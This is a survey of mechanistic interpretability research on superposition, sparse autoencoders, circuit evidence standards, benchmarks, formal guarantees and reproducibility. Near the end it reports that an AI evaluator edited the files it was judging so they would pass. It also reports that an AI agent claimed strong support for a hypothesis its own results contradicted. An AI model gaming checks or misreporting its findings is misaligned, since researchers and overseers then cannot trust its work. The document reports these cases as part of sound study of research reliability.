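The ReLU is essential. When only one feature is active, with value 1, the importance-weighted error is:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

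The first part falls as the network stores more features, and the second is the penalty for interference. A linear network has no ReLU, so an overlap of −1 counts as much as an overlap of 1. Storing two equally important features in opposite directions would add 2 to the loss, while dropping one would add only 1. The ReLU removes negative interference, so storing both adds nothing. A slightly negative b can also remove interference from small positive overlaps, such as those between neighbouring corners of a pentagon.

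### Phase changes and shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of rarity and importance for the second feature. Depending on the combination, the networks dropped the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp, and the team called them phase changes.

The on/off example shows where such boundaries come from. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, dropping the second gives a loss of Ip, dropping the first gives p, and storing both gives (1 + I)p². Storing both gives the lowest loss when p is below 1/2 if the features are equally important, but only when p is below about 0.09 if one matters ten times as much as the other. When two of these losses cross, the best weights jump directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

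Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced different parts of the toy results, and their comments appear with the original paper. They confirmed that superposition occurs in this setting, but qualified the original account of when it occurs. The Redwood group found that the boundaries looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias term b, and found that one of the transitions is smooth. He also found another solution when both features are common and important, in which the network gives them nearly the same weight and confuses them.

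With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions arranged themselves into regular shapes. The team measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. The scores clustered at 1/2 and a few other fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Similar shapes solve the problem of how electrons spread out on a sphere.

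Elhage and colleagues thought this seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be peculiar to their model. Later work supports their caution. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a different loss tends to form one large block of overlapping features, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

The toy model builds in much of what researchers would like to discover about real networks. The experimenters know every feature because they generated the data, and the network stores features linearly by design. The features are also independent in the main experiments, whereas in real photographs, features such as fur and ears tend to appear together. When the team made features occur together, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions. It gave opposite directions to features that never occur together.

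### From overlapping directions to mixed neurons

The basic toy model does not have neurons in the usual sense. It applies no non-linearity to h, so rotating all the directions together would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, and no single coordinate has a special role. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a second network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 ReLU neurons. When every feature was always present, each neuron represented one feature. When each feature was present 0.1% of the time, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, both kinds of neuron occurred in the same layer, and the neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature.

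This resembles real networks, which also mix clean and polysemantic neurons. The team noted two more similarities. The proportion of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and neurons in the first layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. The team attributed both to the rarity of the features involved. A floppy ear is rarer than an edge, and a feature that separates the German word "die" from the English word is rarely active.

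These similarities are weak tests of the theory. The team had not measured how rare features are in real networks, and listed this as an open question. Without that measurement, rarity can explain mixing in the late layers of an image classifier as easily as in the first layer of a language model, so it is hard to say which pattern would have counted against the theory.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in 2023 with sparse probes, which are linear probes that can use only a few neurons. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), they found many features in superposition in early layers and dedicated neurons for high-level features in middle layers. A sparse probe can show whether a feature sits in one neuron or is spread over several, but a feature can be spread out without being in superposition.

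Suppose one layer has a single neuron that computes x₁ − x₂, as in the toy example. Another layer has two neurons, which compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The second layer has no superposition, because it stores two features in two perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. In both layers, a linear probe on the x₁ − x₂ neuron explains half of the variation in either feature. Only a probe on both neurons in the second layer recovers the features exactly.

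To establish superposition, researchers would have to recover more features than the layer has dimensions. This is difficult with probes, which test only for properties that someone has thought of in advance. A failed probe also doesn't establish that the feature is absent. In the one-neuron example, a linear probe never explains more than half of the variation, while the ReLU outputs explain 99% when each feature is present 1% of the time. A successful probe, meanwhile, doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

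There is stronger evidence of overlap in the final step of language models, which converts the residual stream into a score for each token. The vocabulary usually contains far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions that produce the scores must overlap. Liu and colleagues (2025) used this to link superposition to how loss falls as models get wider, and open language models fitted their prediction. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the analysis treats each token as a feature and covers only this final step, not the layers that contain the polysemantic neurons.

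### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

The simplest alternative is that feature directions are perpendicular but do not line up with neurons, as in the two-neuron layer. Bereska and Gavves also illustrate this possibility. If it is correct, a layer never holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions, and some rotation of its activations would give one feature per axis. Under superposition, no rotation can do this because there are more features than axes.

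The capacity account is closer to a refinement of superposition than a rival. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives, which is the same quantity as Dᵢ. Capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training has to divide the dimensions among the features. Many features end up with a full dimension or none. Features share dimensions only when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them.

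In their model, sharing also depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values. Sharing can help only if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. An on/off feature that is on 10% of the time has a kurtosis of about 8, and one that is on half the time has a kurtosis of 1. If an on/off feature is usually off, its kurtosis is above 3 only when it is on less than about 21% of the time.

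The capacity account therefore predicts that the most important features should have their own dimensions, moderately important ones should share, and the rest should be missing. Checking this in a language model would require measuring each feature's importance. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) describes a simpler test, in which researchers divided a fixed number of weights among more neurons in small networks that compute logical rules. The features became less entangled and accuracy improved, as the account predicts.

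Lecomte and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason that a neuron can come to represent several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random initial weights can make the same neuron the best starting point for several features, and noise or a penalty on activity can then keep those features on that neuron. The researchers proved that a constant fraction of features can end up sharing neurons for this reason even when neurons outnumber features. As a rough illustration, if 1,000 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about 26% of the neurons would end up with two or more.

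If a shortage of dimensions causes mixing, mixing should disappear once there are enough neurons for every feature, whereas accidental collisions should only become rarer. The logical-rules experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict less mixing with more neurons.

Retraining a network from new random weights gives ambiguous evidence. If features share neurons by accident, the pairings should differ each time. Superposition should favour pairs of features that rarely occur together, but many pairings are equally good, so they could differ too. Gurnee and colleagues later found that few neurons match across retrained versions of GPT-2, which fits either explanation.

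Some features may also need more than one dimension. Curve orientations and days of the week seem to lie on loops, and counting each point on a loop as a separate feature would overestimate how many features a layer holds. If so, activations should pass smoothly through meaningful in-between values, such as a curve whose orientation falls between those of two detectors, whereas separate features in superposition have no such values. This explanation accounts better for inflated counts than for neurons with unrelated meanings, since cat faces and car fronts don't lie on a natural scale. It is also compatible with superposition, because loops can overlap too.

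### Compressing a layer on purpose

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested compression with features that a network had learned from text, rather than features that the experimenters had invented:

1. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on a signal at a time.
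2. They checked that these neurons had clear meanings. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict which new texts would make the neuron fire. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting text. Guessing would score 50%.
3. They took the middle layer and trained 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce its output from the same input. The normalised error was 0.078, where 0 is perfect.
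4. They recorded which of the new neurons were active whenever each original neuron was.

The new neurons were polysemantic. One combined four original neurons, which promoted body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each original neuron, and each new neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 original ones.

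The figure of 150 adds little to the figure of 20. If 8,192 neurons each connect to 20 of 1,024 others, each of the 1,024 must have 160 connections on average. The main finding is that each neuron's connections are concentrated on about 20 others, and the researchers confirmed with a random baseline that this does not arise by chance.

They also predicted each new neuron's weights as a weighted average of the weights of the original neurons it seemed to combine. The predicted and actual weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled weights. This supports the idea that the new neurons combine the original ones, but a similarity of 0.60 leaves most of each weight vector unexplained.

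Original neurons that often fired together also seemed to map onto similar sets of new neurons, although the toy model tended to keep such features apart. This result is harder to interpret because the method would tend to produce it however the network stores the original neurons. If two neurons are active on nearly the same words, the average activity of the new neurons will be nearly the same for both.

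The experiment is good evidence that compression can turn clean neurons into mixed ones in a network that processes natural language. But it does not isolate compression as the cause, because the new layer also lacked the rule that only eight neurons can be active. Training an ordinary layer of 8,192 neurons to copy the original would separate the effects of the two changes.

Another comparison in the study suggests that the rule matters. When the team trained a whole model with 8,192 ordinary neurons per layer, its neurons scored 66.7% on the description test, not much better than the 60.5% for a model with 1,024, so adding neurons was not enough to produce clean ones. The larger model may have stored even more features in superposition, or its features may not have lined up with neurons for some other reason.

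The clean model also shows that superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons. Each of its layers writes 8,192 different directions into a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so those directions must overlap even though the neurons have clear meanings. Conversely, the rotated two-neuron layer has polysemantic neurons but no overlap.

The inference about ordinary language models therefore remains unconfirmed. Bereska and Gavves treat superposition as a working hypothesis alongside rotation and the effects of noise in training. Shi and colleagues write that the relative contributions of these causes in a trained model "have not been measured". Measuring them would require a reliable list of the model's features, but sparse autoencoders, the main tool for making one, already assume that the features are sparse and linear.

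## Do sparse autoencoders confirm superposition?

If a layer of a language model stores more features than it has dimensions, a researcher with the right tool could extract and count those features. In 2023, two teams reported substantial progress towards this using sparse autoencoders.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained an SAE to reconstruct the neurons' activations from a dictionary of 4,096 entries, eight times the number of neurons, and argued that the typical entry was interpretable.

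One entry fired on Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the entry fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron matched this behavior. The entry's direction had appreciable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team acknowledged picking this example because it was easy to check.

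Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two Pythia models. They scored each direction the autoencoders learned by how well a language model could predict its activity from a written description. These directions scored higher on average than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and directions from two older methods. They concluded that it is possible "to resolve superposition in language models".

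As an argument for superposition, these results need four premises:

- Many more interpretable directions than dimensions describe the layer's activations well.
- The directions reflect what the network learned, and not just the text or the SAE's own training.
- Each direction is one feature, so that counting directions counts features.
- The network uses these directions in its own computation.

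Bricken and colleagues took an "agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Counting features

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 entries on the same 512 neurons, so a dictionary of 4,096 entries is not in itself evidence of superposition. The argument for superposition depends on the entries being interpretable, and even interpretable entries can outnumber the features.

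*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses an example of three colours and three shapes to show how an SAE can find more interpretable directions than a layer has features, even without superposition. Suppose a layer has six neurons, one for each colour and each shape. An SAE with six entries could copy them, and a blue square would activate "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each. SAE training commonly penalises the sum of the strengths, which here is 2. An SAE with nine entries could instead have one for each combination, with "blue square" pointing halfway between the "blue" and "square" neurons. It would reproduce the same activation with a single strength of √2, about 1.41, and so incur a smaller penalty.

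Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2 small. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model that saw only the components' descriptions picked the right direction from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components explained 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may not fully account for many of them.

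Entries also split as dictionaries grow. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it became three entries, for letters, digits and encoded text. All four descriptions are accurate, so the number of features depends on how finely the dictionary divides them.

Some new entries in larger dictionaries capture information that smaller dictionaries miss, rather than fragments or combinations of existing entries. Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that many of them improved the reconstruction. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in a dictionary of 768 were not close to it. In all, 657 of the 1,536 entries had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

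This is better evidence for superposition than the raw count, since the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions. But any 768 independent directions can reproduce every activation exactly if they can all be active at once, with positive or negative strengths. The smaller dictionary misses information only because it must describe each activation with about 35 entries. No dictionary size tested was complete, and the reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 entries to 1.14 at 98,304.

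### Different dictionaries from the same activations

If an SAE recovers a fixed list of features, training it again should recover the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired each entry in one dictionary with a different entry in the other, so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They called a pair shared if its members had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in the weights that detect the entry and in the direction it writes. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

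Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, made a similar comparison using only the directions.

| Team | Model | Entries shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 | 52% to 54% |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 9% to 11% |

The two figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models differ partly because the teams trained their dictionaries on different amounts of text and different parts of the network. Paulo and Belrose found in Pythia that dictionaries become more alike with longer training and less alike with more entries.

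The design of the SAE matters too. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work that found over 90% of entries shared in GPT-2, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that training was robust to the seed. Those SAEs were smaller and penalised the total strength of the entries, whereas most of Paulo and Belrose's allowed a fixed number of entries to be active at a time. When Paulo and Belrose tried the older design, the SAEs shared more entries. Cho and colleagues suspected that SAEs differed between seeds because some of the training text was foreign to the model, so they trained SAEs on text the model had generated. These were more consistent across seeds than SAEs trained on collections of instructions, but not more consistent than those trained on ordinary web text.

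Some of the entries that failed to reappear were meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in all, and about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt one possible defense of the superposition argument, that the network has far more features than one dictionary can hold and each SAE finds a different sample of them. In its experiments, the entries that reappeared carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually and mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text. The paper also shows, using artificial data, that SAEs can find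 the same small group of dimensions each time but divide it into different directions. A circle of weekdays or a loop of curve orientations could cause this in a real network. Combining the dictionaries from several seeds would then count the same feature many times.

### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the premise that the directions reflect what the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

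- a network with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and spread as the trained ones;
- a network with random weights that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input;
- the network as it stood before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained network received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

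Each SAE's dictionary had 64 entries per activation dimension, and at most 32 entries in the whole dictionary could be active at once. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 entries from each SAE. It was then shown other texts with some tokens marked, and used each description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones on which the entry had been active.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations, the trained and random networks were also much closer to each other than to the control.

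The sampled entries show how an untrained network can score so well. In one random network, an entry in layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, far more than its residual stream has dimensions, so the tokens' vectors overlap even before training. Tokens are also very sparse because each position holds only one. An SAE can recover many of them, and an entry that fires on one word is easy to describe.

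Heap and colleagues suggest that the text may already have the structure that SAEs look for. If an input x is a sum of a few sparse features, x = Dz, where D holds their directions and z their strengths, then multiplying by any weight matrix W, even a random one, gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same sparse features along new directions. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and in toy experiments the team found that a small random network could make its input look sparser. They left open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of the text or add to it.

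Some controls do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity spread across different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random networks most entries stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had entries that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues also report that Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Their own results agree for the smallest Pythia model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also report that in chess-playing networks, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

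SAEs can therefore find things that training put into a network, but a high average score does not show that they have. The overlap in random networks is also real, but it arises because the vocabulary is larger than the residual stream. It does not show whether training leads a network to pack in features of its own, which is the question the toy model of superposition addressed.

### Dictionaries with random parts

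SAEs have also been tested on trained networks with limits on what the SAE itself can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. In one version, the dictionary directions never changed from their random starting values. In another, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the weights that decide when a dictionary entry fires stayed random.

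| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random | Detecting weights fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts (average of success and precision) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

These figures are for Gemma, and the two rows come from different SAE designs. The SAE whose directions stayed near their random start scored 0.88 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. In one setting of a test of whether a single entry could identify a concept such as sentiment, directions fixed at random and trained directions both scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. The team attributes this to the tens of thousands of entries, some of which will match any concept by chance.

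The close matches come mostly from the version whose directions could move within a limit, and that limit was loose. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to that value, which is not far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a shared entry. The fully fixed directions are a cleaner baseline, and they left 42% of the variation unexplained, against 15% for the trained SAE. Training the directions therefore matters, but the standard scores differ little between a learned dictionary and a partly random one, so a good score is weak evidence that the entries are the network's own features.

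Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data they had built to contain superposition, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one of four SAE designs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, though they reconstructed about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as the team expects in real networks, the best design recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. The SAEs found the common features and missed the rare ones, which superposition is supposed to make room for.

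An SAE can therefore fail in a network that does use superposition. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs did badly on practical tasks, including negative results from Google DeepMind in 2025. These results don't rule out superposition, because the SAEs may have missed the relevant features or mixed them up. Whether SAEs do well on practical tasks is also still disputed. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper titled *Actually, sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*.

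### What causal tests can establish

The premise that the network uses the directions has better support, at least for individual entries. An SAE is trained only on activations, so an entry's effect on the network's output is an independent check. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic entry's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, as expected from the entry's description. The dictionary from a second model, trained from a different seed, also contained an Arabic entry, and the two entries' activity had a correlation of 0.91.

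On the IOI task, Cunningham and colleagues changed the activations in one layer of a Pythia model to try to make it treat a sentence about Alice and Bob as though it were about Alice and Vanessa. Changing sets of SAE entries got the model's predictions close to the target with fewer and smaller edits than changing principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

As the editing scores in the table show, even a dictionary of random directions can support fairly successful edits if the researcher may choose which of its 73,728 entries to change. This is because enough random directions can be combined to produce almost any change. A successful edit with selected entries therefore shows that the combined change matters, but not that the network treats each entry as a unit. The Arabic test is more convincing because the researchers used the entry's meaning to predict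 what removing it would do.

The SAE results thus support a more modest claim than the one from 2023. SAEs find directions that are often more interpretable than neurons, and researchers can describe, remove and test these directions one at a time. To determine whether the network itself has a separate feature for Arabic script, and how many other features share the same 512 neurons, researchers would need a method whose results do not depend on dictionary size or random seed.

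## How have the field's standards of evidence changed?

The evidence that a strong paper offers has changed several times since the 2020 papers on curve detectors. Researchers now compare sparse autoencoders with ones trained from a new random seed and ones trained on a network with random weights. The curve detector papers relied on neither check.

| Period | Typical evidence | Example | Question it left open |
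|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Several kinds of observation that agree | Seven arguments about ten curve detectors | Did the researchers pick a favourable case? |
| 2022 | Interventions, judged by stated criteria | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality for the IOI circuit | Does the verdict depend on how they ran the test? |
| 2023–2024 | Checks of the tests themselves | Patches that work through a dormant path | What would the method find in a network with nothing to find? |
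| 2025–2026 | Baselines, repeated runs, statistics and other models | SAEs trained on random networks | How much of the older work would pass? |

Li and colleagues compared their Othello probes with a random network around 2022, and Bolukbasi and colleagues published an early warning, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, around 2021. They found that the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in BERT, a language model from Google, could share a clear theme in one collection of text and suggest a different theme in another. A researcher who used only one collection would have been confident in a wrong interpretation.

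Wang and colleagues' criteria let anyone measure whether a circuit failed. Miller and colleagues then found that the faithfulness score depends on the details of the test, so researchers needed a way to evaluate the tests themselves.

### Models with a known answer

When two methods disagree about GPT-2 small, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Known-answer models avoid this problem because researchers choose the mechanism first and then build a network that contains it. Tracr, which produced Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, compiles a program into a network, so the program supplies the correct circuit.

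Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, and only the compiled circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. A method can therefore work well on compiled networks and still work poorly on a language model. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of semi-synthetic networks, is a compromise between compiled and ordinary trained networks. Researchers trained each network to implement a circuit they had chosen.

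*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, uses one network of this kind and four ordinary language models. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, whose IOI sentences use names and objects absent from the public data. One track tests how well a method finds the parts of a model that matter for a task, and the other tests how well it finds a particular variable in the activations, such as the 1 that a model carries when it adds two numbers.

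Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the parts that help the model do the task, and others want everything that affects the answer, including parts that make it worse. The benchmark starts from one formula:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. The team computes f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and derives two scores:

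- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best.

If a method's circuits had f = 1.4 at every size, the first score would be an excellent 1.4, but the second would be 0.4 because the circuits overshoot the model. Researchers need both scores because, for example, leaving the negative name movers out of the IOI circuit raises the first score even though the real model contains them.

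Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients, or learn which connections to keep, did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activations. The researchers take these clear differences as a sign of real progress. However, distributed alignment search had an advantage over SAEs because it trains on examples of the variable and they do not.

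### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the many statistical tests they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system that contains no relevant mechanism.

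Its own example is a BERT model with random weights. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and several directions in its activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level. If a researcher tests 100 directions unrelated to sentiment at that level, about five will pass by luck. A simple probe also classified the sentences better than chance.

The paper calls this the easy case, because a standard correction for the number of tests removes the correlations. The harder cases are effects that are well above chance but no stronger than those in a random network. Othello-GPT's linear colour probes come close to this, since they did little better than the same probes on a random network.

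The proposed rule is to run the same method on the same architecture with random weights and report a finding only if the trained network does clearly better. For other baselines, researchers can randomise a single block, rotate the activations at random, or use a partly trained copy. For probes, the comparison with random weights removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

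A random network cannot catch every mistake, and the paper separates four. The examples below come from studies of the early findings.

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the sample, seed or settings | Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No linear probe reads disc colour well in Othello-GPT |
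| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two largely separate circuits both solve IOI |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement is not about the thing claimed | A probe reads the board in layers where editing it has no effect |

Ordinary statistics can address estimation error, and random networks can address much of the mismatch between measurements and claims. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem. For probes and SAEs, it suggests allowing fewer kinds of explanation. For circuits, it suggests testing more kinds of intervention, because different circuits may produce the same results on one test and different results on another.

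It also recommends giving up the search for the one true algorithm. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, and says researchers should state in advance which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They would then ask how well a circuit predicts the network's behaviour under specified interventions, rather than whether it is the correct circuit.

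### From one model to others

Even a result that beats every baseline may hold for only one trained network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways two models could share a mechanism. Their attention heads might do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit at similar depths, connect to the same kinds of parts, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

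Trott tested when heads that attend to the previous token emerge, and at what depth, in four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Models of the same size followed almost the same course, and larger models developed this attention earlier and more strongly. The depth of the heads varied much more.

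A retrained GPT-2 small would therefore probably have counterparts of the IOI circuit's previous-token heads, but not necessarily at the same layer and head positions (2.2 and 4.11). Trott measured only where the heads attend and notes that this is not enough to show what they do.

### Guarantees instead of samples

Compact proofs, which guarantee a small network's accuracy, are one way to avoid relying on sampled inputs. In 2026, other teams proposed guarantees for circuits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, addressed the problem that changing a few example sentences can change the circuit a search returns. Their method works with any search:

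1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat many times and record how often each part appears in the circuit.
4. Include parts that appear in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude parts that are absent equally often, and leave the rest undecided.

The guarantee comes from the deletions. If someone alters r examples, a run leaves out all of them with probability pʳ, and the alteration cannot affect that run. The share of runs that include a part can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, five altered examples can lower a part's share by at most 41 percentage points, which still leaves it in more than half the runs. Six could lower it by 47 points and lose the majority. The general limit is:

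r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

On language tasks, including IOI, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers only stability, so a search that returned the same wrong circuit every time would satisfy it.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network over a whole continuous range of inputs or replacement values. Ordinary tests only sample that range. The proofs were for image classifiers, not language models.

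They also used a toy network to show how much the meaning of "minimal" can vary. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts, which it combines with XOR, giving 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Part v₁ is x₂, v₂ and v₃ are both x₁, v₄ and v₅ are both x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The identical pairs cancel, so the output is x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example circuit |
|---|---|---|
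| Quasi-minimal | There is a part whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

All four circuits reproduce the network exactly. The last two share no parts, so even a perfect guarantee isn't enough to identify one circuit as the mechanism.

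In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied formal checks to sparse autoencoders and similar replacement networks. They looked for paraphrases that change which 20 dictionary entries are most active. For a GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap between the original and new top-20 lists to 0.37 on average across layers, or roughly 11 shared entries. Rephrasing the whole sentence could reduce it to 0.13, or about five.

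The autoencoder is only part of the cause, because the model itself predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-word changes. After retraining an autoencoder to be easier to verify, Ladner and Althoff could prove that only two or three of the top 20 entries would survive. Their software cannot yet handle a complete language model, so they checked the model one layer at a time.

### What happens when someone reruns the code

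Most of these proposals assume that the original experiment can be repeated. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Story is Not the Science* on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. An AI evaluator reran the code, tried to repeat the results without seeing the original report, and filled in a yes-or-no checklist.

More than 90% of the pieces had at least one reproducibility failure. Two-thirds of the sample came from agents, so this is not the failure rate of published studies. The standard was also strict, since a piece counted as failing if it failed one item in any of three runs. The items covered repetitive code as well as wrong results, and the agents fixed many of their coding errors a few steps later.

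Some failures were more serious. An agent studying how GPT-2 predicts acronyms reported a score of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. One human-written project had no code for two of the analyses in its paper, and another included a notebook file that would not open.

The evaluator itself needs checking. Three of the researchers reviewed the same work by hand, one per piece, and found 87 problems. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed. When it could not run code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was judging so that they would pass, so the team had to restrict its access.

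### Agents that already know the answer

One of the agents in that audit tried to replicate the IOI result. Its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, yet the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents may be remembering published conclusions.

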